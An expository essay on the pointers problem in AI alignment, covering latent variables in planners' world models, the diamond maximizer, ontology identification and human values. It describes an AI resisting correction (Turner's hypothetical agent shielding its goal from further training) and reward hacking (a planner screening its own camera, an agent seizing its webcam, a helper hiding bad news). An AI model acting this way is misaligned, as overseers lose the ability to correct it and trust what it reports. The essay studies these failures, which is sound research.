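# The pointers problem: what makes a variable in a planner's world model refer to a real object

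## World models, latent variables and what a planner's goal can be about

The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, the variables in a world model correspond to, what that correspondence consists in, and when it fails. Its usual statement comes from *The Pointers Problem* (2020) by John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment and took the name from posts by another researcher, Abram Demski. When someone thinks about a tree, the thought seems to be about the tree itself rather than a variable in a model, much as a pointer in a computer program holds the location of something stored elsewhere.

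The pointers problem becomes a practical one for machines that choose actions using a learned model. A designer can give the machine a goal in the model's own terms, such as "the diamond is in the vault", with no guarantee that the model's "diamond" variable refers to real diamonds.

### The parts of a planner

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms use "working models" of their surroundings to try out actions mentally before taking them. The term "world model" has since been applied to so many kinds of system that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that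 supports understanding, prediction or decisions. For planning, a narrower definition is enough, in which a world model is the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including what will happen if the system takes a given action.

Engineers usually describe an agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state *s*, which the agent never observes directly. The agent takes an action *a*, the state changes with probabilities that depend on *s* and *a*, and the agent receives an observation *o* whose probability depends on the new state.

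An observable is a quantity that the system or its overseers receive directly, such as a camera image or the reading on a scale. A latent variable is a quantity in the model that the system has to infer, such as where an object is or whether a door out of view is locked. Most of what people care about is latent. Wentworth points out that human goals are about trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever about the photon counts at the back of the eye. Observables also don't fully determine the latent variables. For example, even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

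Zhu warns against confusing the latent variable, usually written *z*, with the state *s*. The state belongs to the environment, whereas the latent is something a network computes from its history of observations and actions, and the two need not match one to one. In Zhu's extreme case, the encoder, the part of the network that turns the history into a latent, outputs the same constant every time. The model can then predict its next latent perfectly, even though the latent carries no information. So a model can predict its own latents very well without those latents being about the world, and designers have to add further training pressures to prevent this.

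That leaves the planner and the objective. A planner is a procedure that searches over actions or plans and picks the one whose predicted result scores best. The objective, written *u*, is the function that does the scoring. It can take predicted observations as its input, in which case the planner chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[u(o) | a]

or it can take predicted latents, in which case the planner chooses the action that maximises

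E[u(z) | a].

E stands for the average over every possible outcome the model predicts, weighted by probability, and "| a" means "if the planner takes action *a*".

Some working planners score plans using latent variables. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the agent receives only images. An encoder turns each image into a latent, and the planner scores a plan by applying a cost function to the last latent the model predicts. Zhu gives a common version of this cost function, the distance between the predicted final latent and the latent of the goal. The planner then typically carries out only the first action of the best plan, gets a new image, and replans.

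### How a goal can fail outside the model

A planner of either kind compares predicted results rather than actual ones, and it acts as though the model were the environment. Its goal can still concern something outside the model. Suppose a traveller relies entirely on an old timetable, picks the best plan according to it, and misses the train. The plan failed because the entry "09:40" referred to a real train, which had left at 09:25.

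Wentworth makes the same point about human wishes. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out. The hope is fulfilled only if the person is in fact happy, however likely the hoper thinks that is. In the formulas, the expectation E[u(z) | a] is only an estimate of how well things will go.

The timetable entry can be wrong only because it is about a particular train. If nothing connected "09:40" to any train, the entry would be neither right nor wrong, and the traveller's plan could not fail. Similarly, we can say that a planner's goal "the diamond is in the vault" has failed only if we can say that the variable in its model refers to the diamond. The thing a variable refers to, if there is one, is its referent.

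Goals come in more kinds than the two formulas suggest. The essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes goals about the environment, the agent's observations, its internal states and its actions. A paperclip maximiser has a goal about the environment, while an agent that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality has one about its observations. The classification is useful, but it takes for granted the hard part, which is how a goal comes to be about any of these things. A designer who writes *u(z)* has written a function of a number inside the machine, and whether this is a goal about the environment depends on what the number refers to.

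### Three plans for one diamond

Suppose a planner is in charge of a diamond in a vault, with a camera pointed at it. (SmartVault is a better-known thought experiment with a similar setup, in which a planner can fool its own cameras.) The planner considers three plans. It can post a guard, who stops nine thieves in ten. It can take the diamond out and leave a glass replica, which hardly anyone will bother to steal. Or it can leave the vault unguarded and put a screen in front of the camera that displays a picture of the diamond. The model assigns each plan three probabilities, which are invented for this example.

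| Plan | The diamond is present | A diamond-like object is present | The camera shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post a guard | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Swap in a glass replica | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Put a screen before the camera | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

A planner that scores plans by the left-hand column posts the guard. It swaps in the glass if it uses the middle column, and puts up the screen if it uses the right-hand column.

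All the predictions in the table are correct. The model predicts that the vault behind the screen will probably be empty, but the planner still puts up the screen if its objective is calculated from the right-hand column. Better predictions would not help, because the problem is which quantity the objective takes as input.

The right-hand column belongs to the formula over observations, E[u(o) | a]. The other two columns are both latents, so moving to E[u(z) | a] at best rules out the screen, but not the glass replica. It may not even rule out the screen, because some encoders, as Zhu notes, compute the latent from the current observation alone. In that case *u(z)* is a function of the camera image, and a good enough picture on the screen scores as well as a diamond. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires a latent state to summarise aspects of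 the world beyond the current observation. That requirement is necessary here but not sufficient, because "a diamond-like object is present" also meets it.

The designer can't settle the matter just by finding the variable labelled "diamond". The essay *Truly Part of You* retells a relevant test from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Early AI programs stored "knowledge" as links between nodes with names like HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND, and McDermott advised renaming a key node G1073 to see whether the program still looked impressive. If the left-hand and middle columns are renamed G1073 and G1074, they can be told apart only by how their values vary with other things, and in ordinary cases they vary together. As long as nobody makes replicas or puts up screens, a diamond is in the vault exactly when a diamond-like object is there and exactly when the camera shows one, so a million records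 of ordinary days would fit all three columns equally well.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, argues that more data can make a system more likely to learn the wrong concept. Suppose someone trains a system to put a strawberry on a pedestal, and a human presses a button whenever a strawberry seems to be there. The label is the last step in a chain that runs from the strawberry to the human's eyes, to a judgement, to a hand on the button. If the human slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, "whatever gets the button pressed" fits that label and no concept of strawberries does. Concepts further down the chain therefore fit the labels at least as well as the strawberry concept, and better whenever the human errs. This argument is about which concept fits the labels best in the limit, and actual training may not reach that concept.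 Yudkowsky allows that a learning method with strong enough limits on complexity might learn the strawberry concept instead.

Watching the planner's choices has a limit of its own. Take any objective *u(z)* over latents and define a new one over observations and actions:

u′(o, a) = E[u(z) | o, a].

u′ is the average value of the latent goal, given what the camera shows and what the planner did. Averaging u′ over the predicted observations gives E[u(z) | a], so the two objectives rank every plan identically. In the vault, suppose the camera is accurate if the planner posts a guard, but the picture is unrelated to the diamond's fate if it puts up the screen. An image of a diamond is then worth 1 under u′ after the planner posts a guard and 0.10 after it puts up the screen. An observer who saw only the planner's choices could not tell whether it values the diamond or certain images after certain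 actions.

The two planners give different scores when the model changes. Suppose the thieves leave town and the model is updated so that an unguarded diamond survives 95 times in 100. A planner that values the diamond raises its score for the screen plan to 0.95, while one with the old table of values for images and actions keeps it at 0.10. A planner's choices under a single fixed model are therefore weak evidence of what its goal is about, and it is somewhat better to compare its choices before and after the model changes.

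### Four questions about a variable

Wentworth asks whether a latent variable corresponds to anything and, if so, to what. A designer who wants to use the variable as a goal also needs to know how to find it in the model, and whether the correspondence will hold once a planner searches for plans that score well on it. Discussions often conflate these questions, although answering one may not answer the others.

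Some variables have no referent, such as Wentworth's example of the concept of a ghost. The concept of a tree has a stronger claim to one, because it picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and anyone who examines one tree learns something about the next. Depression is an intermediate case, which Abram Demski (2021) takes from psychology in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. People treat it as a single hidden cause of many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. A model may include a variable because it makes prediction simpler or faster, which doesn't establish that the variable refers to something real. Evidence that it does comes partly from scientific findings about what the world contains, and partly from theorems about which variables any good model of the same data would have to share.

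The columns of the table differ in what the variable refers to, and experiments can do less to settle that than they can the other questions. An experimenter can put glass in the vault and see whether the variable goes up. If it does, the variable may mean "diamond-like object" and be correct, or it may mean "diamond" and be mistaken. Both readings fit that result and every further result of the same kind. Choosing between them requires a theory of reference, an account of what makes a state be about one thing and not another, and the evidence for such theories is mostly philosophical argument. Experiments still matter because these theories rely on facts about causes and training history that an experimenter can check.

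Finding the variable is a separate task. Even if a model contains a quantity that refers only to the diamond, the designer may be unable to say which of the model's many thousands of numbers, or which combination of them, it is. This question is the most open to ordinary measurement. Researchers can build a case in which they know where the diamond is, apply a method for picking out the variable, and count the errors. They don't need a theory of reference to do this, because they have stipulated the right answer. Demski cautions that the variable should correlate robustly with the truth, not with the overseers' estimate of it, since a system can raise its correlation with the estimate by fooling the overseers. Theorems can also help by showing that some kinds of training data leave several candidates tied, no matter how much data there is.

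The link may also break during use. Arbital's *Environmental goals* shows this with a toy problem that resembles the vault. In a first phase, the designers restrict the agent's actions to a narrow range. Within that range, certain features of the environment stay at zero, and while they do, the reward signal equals the intended goal, an apricot on a plate, for every action the agent can take. When the range widens, the agent can change those features, and some of their settings produce the reward without an apricot, more easily than before.

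This is why a high rate of agreement on ordinary cases is little reassurance. Suppose the left-hand and right-hand columns agree on 999 plans out of 1,000, and the exception is the screen. A planner that picks a plan at random will almost never pick the screen, but one that searches all 1,000 for the highest score in the right-hand column will always pick it, because 0.99 is higher than 0.90. Evidence about whether the link holds therefore has to include the search. Formal models of agents can show when an incentive to tamper arises, and trials and observations of trained systems can show whether those systems act on it. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes a convincing trial. The system should have a causal model of its environment, be able to learn goals about its sense data as well as about their causes, and be able to spoof its own senses or make fake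 objects. It passes if it keeps pursuing the real thing when the fake is available.

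## The diamond maximizer: a simple goal in a model whose physics may change

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses the problem of specifying a program that would make about as much diamond as is physically possible, given a computer of practically unlimited power. If a planner in this setting guarded a glass replica instead of a diamond, neither limited computing power nor a vaguely worded goal could explain the mistake.

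Yudkowsky picked diamond because it is simple, whereas human values might be hard to put into a machine just because they are complicated. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The agent's utility, the number its objective assigns to an outcome, is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. An early version of the definition mistakenly said three other carbon atoms, which describes graphite, until a reader named Malcolm Ocean asked whether it should be four.

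In the simplest version of the problem, the agent runs on a computer that nothing in the world can damage, and it meets no other agents like itself. Yudkowsky thinks the main remaining difficulty is ontology identification. An ontology is the set of kinds of things a model uses to describe the world. Ontology identification means finding how a model represents the concepts in a goal when the model's ontology differs from the designer's or may change.

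Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two things the designer may not know. The first, the "unknown substrate", is what diamonds ultimately consist of. Protons consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something physicists haven't discovered. The second, the "unknown representation", is where diamonds appear in the agent's model. A designer with a perfect theory of carbon could still look inside the machine and see only ones and zeroes.

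### AIXI-tl: predictions without diamonds

AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. It treats the world as an unknown computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs what the agent senses, including a reward signal. AIXI considers every such program, initially gives shorter ones more weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI-tl is a finite version that considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*.

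To make a diamond maximizer out of AIXI-tl, the designer would replace the reward with diamonds. The agent would choose the action *a* that maximises

Σ P(h) · N(h, a),

where the sum runs over all the programs *h*, P(h) is the weight the agent now gives to *h*, and N(h, a) is the amount of diamond that will exist if *h* is right and the agent does *a*.

Nobody knows how to write N, a general rule for getting from an arbitrary program to a number of diamonds. The designer can interpret a program's output, because it has to match the stream of bits from the agent's webcam. The program may well contain a model of the world that is accurate to the atom, but its inner workings need not follow any format.

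Arbital gives an extreme example. A program might predict the webcam's images by simulating a whole universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and has some reason to forecast what the agent senses. To count the diamonds, N would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts and find a concept resembling "diamond" in them. Even then, N could get the total only if someone there had worked it out.

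The designer could instead define N over the output and have the agent maximise pictures of diamonds. The agent might then build a machine that seizes its webcam and shows it such pictures. This is the same failure as putting a screen in front of the vault's camera.

### AIXI-atomic: diamonds outside the simulation

The natural remedy is to allow only hypotheses that the designers can read. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, as in 1900. They build AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. Each atom is a token with a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. N is now easy to write because it counts the tokens numbered 6 whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

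The agent first gives each atomic universe a probability. A fixed rule converts the simulated light falling on a simulated webcam into predicted webcam data, and the agent updates its probabilities as real data come in. For each action, it counts the diamond in every universe, weights the counts by probability and adds them up. In the thought experiment, the simulated physics also reproduces everything the designers have observed so far.

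Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. Classical atoms don't behave this way themselves, but they can make up a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest atomic universe that fits the data is therefore probably one containing an enormous computer that simulates our physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam.

This hypothesis makes excellent predictions, though it sounds silly. It also implies that the diamonds we know are only data in the giant computer, so N doesn't count them. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in an outside universe that doesn't exist. According to Arbital, it is not obvious what the agent would do in practice.

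Letting the agent consider quantum universes doesn't help if N stays the same. Suppose it gives them a probability of 0.999999. N finds no carbon tokens there and returns zero whatever the agent does, so the expected score of an action is

0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × (diamond in the atomic universes).

Suppose an agent values only diamonds made of classical atoms and believes there is a one-in-a-million chance that the world consists of such atoms. That unlikely case decides every choice, because the agent sees no value in any outcome where the atoms are not classical. It therefore behaves exactly as if it were certain that the world consists of classical atoms.

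Designers today could write N for quantum fields. But physicists have believed in quantum fields for less than a century. The design would fail if anything more fundamental existed, so its designers should at least state their assumption that nothing does.

A thought experiment like this can refute a design, because one failure is enough. It can also show that more computing power wouldn't fix the problem, since the agent already has as much as it could use. It can't show that every design fails, or how often trained systems will fail in a similar way. Even the case against AIXI-atomic depends on a guess about which atomic universe is simplest, and nobody can check that guess by running the agent.

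### Carrying a goal into a new model

A sensible diamond-maker who learned about nuclei would conclude that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons in their nuclei, and would keep making diamonds. Specifying an agent that does this is the problem of utility rebinding, which means redefining a goal's terms when the model's ontology changes so that the goal still concerns the same things. Arbital says there are no candidate formulas for it.

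*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed a method for translating a utility function from an old model to a new one, which worked for very small models. De Blanc also considered defining utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the ontology changes, but rejected this because a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

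Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action *x*, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. De Blanc looks for a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by that distribution.

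To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a mapping in the other direction, here called ψ, and requires that each model be able to stand in for the other. If we take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree about the sensors. The best φ and ψ are those that minimise

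Σₓ KL(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ KL(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of each matrix. It measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The search started from random mappings and sometimes got stuck on poor ones. The best of ten runs gave the mapping below. The last column applies the same mapping to a different goal, standing on the old square 2.

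| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. This case is easy because the agent can see when it is at the right end, so matching the sensor readings is enough to determine which new position the goal corresponds to. But the agent can't see the difference between the old squares 2 and 3. If the goal is square 2, the new middle square gets half the utility, and whether that is correct depends on why anyone wanted the agent on square 2.

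The method would do worse in the vault. Suppose the old model has two states, "diamond" and "empty", and the new one adds "glass replica", which looks the same to the camera and responds to the planner's actions in the same way. Mapping the replica to "empty" would make the sensor predictions wrong, because in the old model an empty vault never produces a picture of a diamond. The best mapping therefore sends the replica to "diamond" and gives it full utility. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the states' names, and nothing in that structure distinguishes the real diamond from the replica.

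De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes it as a preliminary attempt and says that much work remains on the question of when a model's answers still hold after its variables change. Later theorems on translation between models address a similar question.

A realistic agent would need more than a mapping between two fixed models, because it would describe the world at several levels at once. It might think about wings when it designs an aeroplane, atoms when it does chemistry and nuclei when it designs a reactor. Arbital calls this kind of model a multi-level map, and says that nobody has proposed a way to do probability theory with one, even with infinite computing power. The agent would also probably need rebinding long before it discovered new physics,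 since it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

One suggestion is to limit the agent to hypotheses written in a language of causes and categories, general enough for any physics but still readable. A program could then search the model for things bonded to four similar things, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, and repeat the search each time the model changes. This approach would fail if the best hypothesis in that language simulated an unreadable program, much as happened to AIXI-atomic.

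### Does carbon-14 count?

New physics can also raise cases that the old goal doesn't cover. An agent that learns about neutrons will find that some carbon nuclei, those of carbon-14, have eight of them instead of the usual six. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. Studying carbon more closely can't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Yudkowsky's definition includes it, but only because he already knew about neutrons and allowed "any number" of them.

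Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People used to dealing with whole human minds learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of the same parts. They could know every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much to care about the chimpanzee. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would settle that moral question, perhaps without anyone noticing.

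If so, an algorithm that uses only facts about the two models is not enough. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle about methods that learn from human answers to a narrow set of factual questions. If identifying an ontology requires understanding human values, it is unclear where such a method would get that understanding.

It may also be hard to tell rebinding from a change of goal. A comment on Nate Soares's *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making* imagines an agent that makes water and then learns there are two kinds, light and heavy. It might decide to make only heavy water, or to put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into light. We could say that its goal has changed, or that it has changed its mind about what the goal referred to. Its behaviour may fit both descriptions, because it depends on probability multiplied by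 utility, which an observer may be unable to separate.

An agent in doubt could ask its programmers, provided it could find them in its new model. If its goal describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms and the new model contains only quantum fields, it may not find them. A reader commenting on the Arbital page thinks this worry is misplaced, because the agent must have learned what a programmer is from its perceptions and can use the same method again under the new physics. On this view, the whole difficulty comes from writing the goal by hand in a fixed ontology, which nobody should do.

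### Training instead of defining

Alex Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, describes how ordinary training might give an agent a diamond goal with no definition at all. The training run is imaginary. (Real agents have learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, but there the game's code settles what a diamond is.)

First, a network learns to predict a large dataset with more diamonds than usual, and Turner hopes that it picks up a human-like concept of diamond. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Next, the trainers reward the robot for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects that aren't diamonds. The network's diamond concept separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones, so Turner expects training to strengthen a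 simple rule, "if a diamond is nearby, approach it".

The tasks then get harder, with mazes and games of chess that always end near a diamond, and the rule develops into a general tendency to plan for diamonds. Turner calls a learned influence on decisions like this a "shard". Eventually the agent understands its own training well enough to protect the diamond shard from further changes, because losing it would mean fewer diamonds. (It also kills everyone, which Turner allows for the purposes of the exercise.)

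This agent seeks typical diamonds, so its trainers don't have to decide what purity or isotopes count as diamond. But Turner lists changes of ontology among the open problems. For example, the agent may believe it is a robot and then learn that it is running on a server farm, which makes it unclear what being "near" a diamond means.

Yudkowsky's strawberry argument applies here, since "whatever gets rewarded" fits the rewards at least as well as "diamond" does. The agent can't find out which was meant by experimenting, either. In Yudkowsky's example, if the agent makes a plastic strawberry that fools the human, the human presses the button, and the experiment seems to confirm that plastic strawberries count. *AGI Ruin* (2022), which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims more generally that there is no known way to use rewards and sensory inputs to point a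 system's goals at particular latent things in its environment. It accepts that humans ended up with some goals about their environment, but says that nobody knows how to produce this on purpose.

Turner answers that early in training the agent has no concept of trainers or rewards, so training can't yet strengthen the concept "whatever gets rewarded". By the time the agent has that concept, Turner argues, the diamond shard is well established, and a few mistaken rewards won't matter much. One commenter replies that this requires what the agent learns early to shape what it learns later, and suspects that the effect fades in very large networks, which may strengthen every concept that fits the rewards.

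The answer is more convincing about the reward button than about the glass replica. An agent can learn "diamond-like object" without knowing anything about its trainers. Trainers can penalise only the fakes they recognise, and they will reward the robot for approaching a replica that fools them.

Soares replied to Turner in October 2022 that training only on diamond tasks won't produce much intelligence, and that once the tasks demand real thinking, the rewards will also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory well. He also argued that the agent will learn goals close to the intended one, such as wanting glittering things, or wanting to be near diamonds rather than wanting diamonds to exist. Once the agent can reflect on its conflicting goals, he added, nobody can predict which will survive. Similarly, a person's quiet unease can outweigh a strong enjoyment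 once they think it over.

Turner answered that mazes and chess do require thinking, and that extra goals are harmless as long as the agent also has a strong diamond shard. Turner agreed that the agent might form the wrong goal, but thought fairly simple measures could prevent it. As for reflection, an agent that bases its decisions mostly on how many diamonds result would reject any change that led to fewer.

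That last argument may well show that an agent's goal would be stable. But the agent would judge "fewer diamonds" by its own concept of a diamond, and if it had learned "diamond-like object" instead, it would protect that just as carefully. What the goal refers to still depends on early training, and Turner's argument about that stage is mostly a prediction about what networks learn easily.

Turner and Soares also disagree about what the problem is. Turner wants an agent that makes many diamonds but also has other goals, and he considers a pure diamond maximizer extremely hard to build and a bad target. Soares says the problem was meant to draw attention to how one could build a mind around a single, clearly separate goal, so a training method that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts misses the point. This disagreement affects how precise the goal has to be. An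 agent that is satisfied with plenty of ordinary diamonds can ignore carbon-14, but a maximizer has to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. If it counts and takes fewer resources to make, the maximizer will fill the universe with it.

Animals manage a similar problem without definitions, which some people see as a reason for optimism. An animal needs real sugar and fat, and it detects them by taste and smell, which respond to the chemistry of food and are harder to fool than sight and hearing. Films and photographs have replaced much of what people used to see in person, but synthetic substitutes have replaced much less of what they eat. A diamond-making machine could likewise start with a sensor for diamond itself, which a picture on a screen would not fool, and build its wider concept of diamond on that.

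Such a sensor would make cheating harder, but its reading would still be an observable. An animal also uses up its food and has to find more, whereas a machine rewarded for touching diamond could keep touching one stone and never make another. Jewellers already use a roughly similar instrument, a probe that tests how well a stone conducts heat. It can tell diamond from glass, but it often misidentifies moissanite as diamond, because this form of silicon carbide conducts heat far better than glass, though less well than diamond.

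## Human values as functions of variables in human world models

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* is about machines that have to get their goals from the people they are built to help, unlike a diamond maximizer, whose designers choose its goal. People form their goals in terms of their own world models, which nobody can read directly.

### A human as a textbook agent

Wentworth idealises a human as a Bayesian agent, one that holds its beliefs as probabilities and updates them correctly when it gets new evidence. The agent's world model is a causal graph, a set of variables X with arrows running from causes to effects. One variable, Xₐ, is the agent's own action. The agent chooses the value *x* that maximises

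E[u(X) | do(Xₐ = x)].

"Do" means that the agent sets the variable itself. Seeing someone open an umbrella is evidence of rain, but opening one yourself doesn't make rain more likely. Wentworth also assumes a clean boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. No human fits these assumptions, but if even such an agent's goals are hard to hand over to a machine, human irrationality can't fully explain the difficulty.

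The inputs to *u* are mostly latent variables, as Wentworth argues from ordinary facts about what people want. People care about how things actually are. For example, they may hope that a missing person is living happily. More data of the same kind won't always reveal how things are, because a happy smile and a forced one can look the same.

The things people value are also high-level, and hardly anyone cares about molecules for their own sake. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so *u* can't take a complete physical description of the world as its input.

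Some of the things people value may not exist. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, rather than merely seem happy.

Finally, people value things they will never think about, such as the happiness of a stranger they will never meet. A utility function can depend on a variable its owner never computes, much as a short program can define an infinite list by storing a rule for producing the next item and producing each item only when it is needed. Programmers call this lazy evaluation. Wentworth thinks human world models are lazy in this sense, which is how a model of a very large world can fit inside a head.

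A lazy agent can still make good decisions, because it only has to compare its options. Suppose its utility is a sum,

u = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ),

and a decision affects only X₃. The other terms are the same whichever option it picks, so it can compare the values of f₃(X₃) and ignore the rest. Most people can order lunch without considering the happiness of a random person in Mumbai, even if they value it. In a comment on Demski's post, Wentworth concludes that people probably never evaluate their values as a whole. They only compare actions that differ in fairly simple ways.

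### Why "actually satisfied" looks like a type error

People want their values to be satisfied in reality, but the inputs to those values are variables in a model. Wentworth therefore calls it a type error to talk about one's values "actually being satisfied". In programming, a type error is giving an operation the wrong kind of input, such as asking for the square root of a word. To apply *u* to the world, we would need a rule that takes a state of the world and returns a value for each variable in the person's model. Such a rule seems to exist for "there is a tree in the garden", but there may be none for "the ghosts are happy".

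The pointers problem is to find this rule and state it precisely enough to use in an AI's objective. In Wentworth's formulation, the problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to the agent's latent variables. The word "functions" matters because one human variable may correspond to a combination of many things. Depression, for instance, might correspond to some function of sleep, mood and appetite.

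Wentworth argues that without an answer, we can't even say what it would mean for an AI to learn human values. Learning them would be like learning to imitate grep, a program that searches text, without having any text.

Several readers thought the ghosts posed no problem, because ghosts that don't exist can't be unhappy and an AI that wastes a little effort on them does no harm. Demski responds with a harder example, in which pleasing your ancestors' ghosts is your main reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering your relatives. Learning that there are no ghosts would then matter a great deal. An AI could still handle this if your beliefs already determined how you would change your mind, because it could work out what you would value in a world without ghosts.

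The hard case is when you don't trust your own reaction. You might keep your values and drop the explanation. You might drop honesty and diligence along with the ghosts, leaving only dancing and physical pleasure. Or you might try to work out which values you would have had anyway. You would want to think carefully, perhaps with help, before an AI treated any of these reactions as revealing your true values.

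A commenter on Demski's post doubts that many people's values depend so heavily on one variable, since most would keep protecting their families whatever they learned about ghosts. That seems right, so ghosts are a slightly misleading example. The more general worry is that an AI could predict the world very well using concepts quite unlike ours, with no variable for trees or happiness either.

### The helper's dilemma

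Suppose a medieval patient asks for help restoring the balance of the four humours. A helper that adopts the patient's world model will prescribe bloodletting, which will probably do harm. A helper that uses modern medicine can predict what will happen to the patient, but its model has no variable for the balance of humours, so it can't tell whether it has done what the patient asked.

Wentworth thinks any AI whose world model is better than a human's faces the same dilemma. If it uses the human's model, its predictions may be wrong, but if it uses its own, the inputs to the human's utility function may be undefined.

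The patient probably really wants to be healthy, and the helper should probably aim for that. But "healthy" is also a variable in the patient's model, although it carries over to the helper's model better than "balanced humours" does. The helper still has to work out that the patient cares about this variable, and what it corresponds to in modern medicine.

Wentworth proposes translating the human's variables into the AI's model as faithfully as possible. Demski considers this close but not quite right. There may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one. Demski also doubts that the person being helped has much reason to want a translation.

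Demski's alternative starts from that person's point of view. Imagine someone who wants to be rid of depression but can't follow the details of how it works. They might meet a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression that led to better treatments, and trust this expert's judgement of who is depressed more than their own. An AI could earn trust in a similar way. It should pursue people's values using models that, according to human beliefs, track the things people care about. Because hidden variables may not exist objectively, Demski says, it is up to us what counts as a more accurate model of them. (Demski has since looked to teleosemantics, on which a state means what it was selected to track.)

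This avoids the need for a perfect translation between two models, but it relies on people being good judges of whom to trust. People can be wrong about an expert, and they could likewise misjudge an AI's model and conclude that it meets Demski's standard.

Wentworth replied to Demski that there is probably a general way to match variables between models, as long as it can report an error when a variable has no match. He agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle these errors. In his later work on natural latents, which are variables that very different minds should arrive at from the same data, he tries to find such a matching method.

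### How helpers go wrong

Wentworth uses the model to explain several failures that might otherwise look unrelated. One can occur when an AI tries to learn your values by having you rank possible worlds from pictures. In one world, a genocide is going on in a country that gets little attention. Hardly any of the pictures show it, so you rank this world about as high as a similar one without a genocide. You give low ranks only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, so the AI concludes that you prefer genocides to go unreported.

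This AI has maximised your estimate, E[u(X)], when it should have maximised u(X). It can raise the estimate by keeping bad news from you. But this diagnosis assumes that u(X) has a real value that your estimate could differ from, and the pointers problem gives us reason to doubt that assumption.

The AI could instead describe the actions it might take and ask you to rank those. It would then maximise

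E[u(X) | do(X_AI = x)],

where X_AI is the AI's action. The expectation has to come from your model, because *u* has no meaning outside it. This would work if you were a perfect reasoner with an accurate model. In reality you can't foresee all the effects of an AI's actions, and your model may be wrong about those you do consider. Some actions may not fit into your model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. It is even unclear what an accurate model would be. We usually call a model accurate if it predicts observations well, but here it has to be accurate about latent variables, which may not correspond to anything.

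The AI also cannot simply infer your values from your behaviour. If nothing you can do affects X₇ in the sum above, you would make the same choices whatever function f₇ was. For example, if X₇ is the happiness of some distant strangers, you would act the same way whether you wished them well, wished them ill or didn't care.

One reader suggested adding up every small thing a person does that might affect such strangers, including donations, votes and lobbying. Wentworth answered that choices carry too little information. If you choose one of a hundred people to give a dollar to, an observer learns that you like that option best, but not how you rank the other ninety-nine or how much you prefer one to another.

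The observer would also have to know whose happiness counts, and "person who counts" is itself a latent variable in your model. *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and finds little research on it, though the survey may have missed some.

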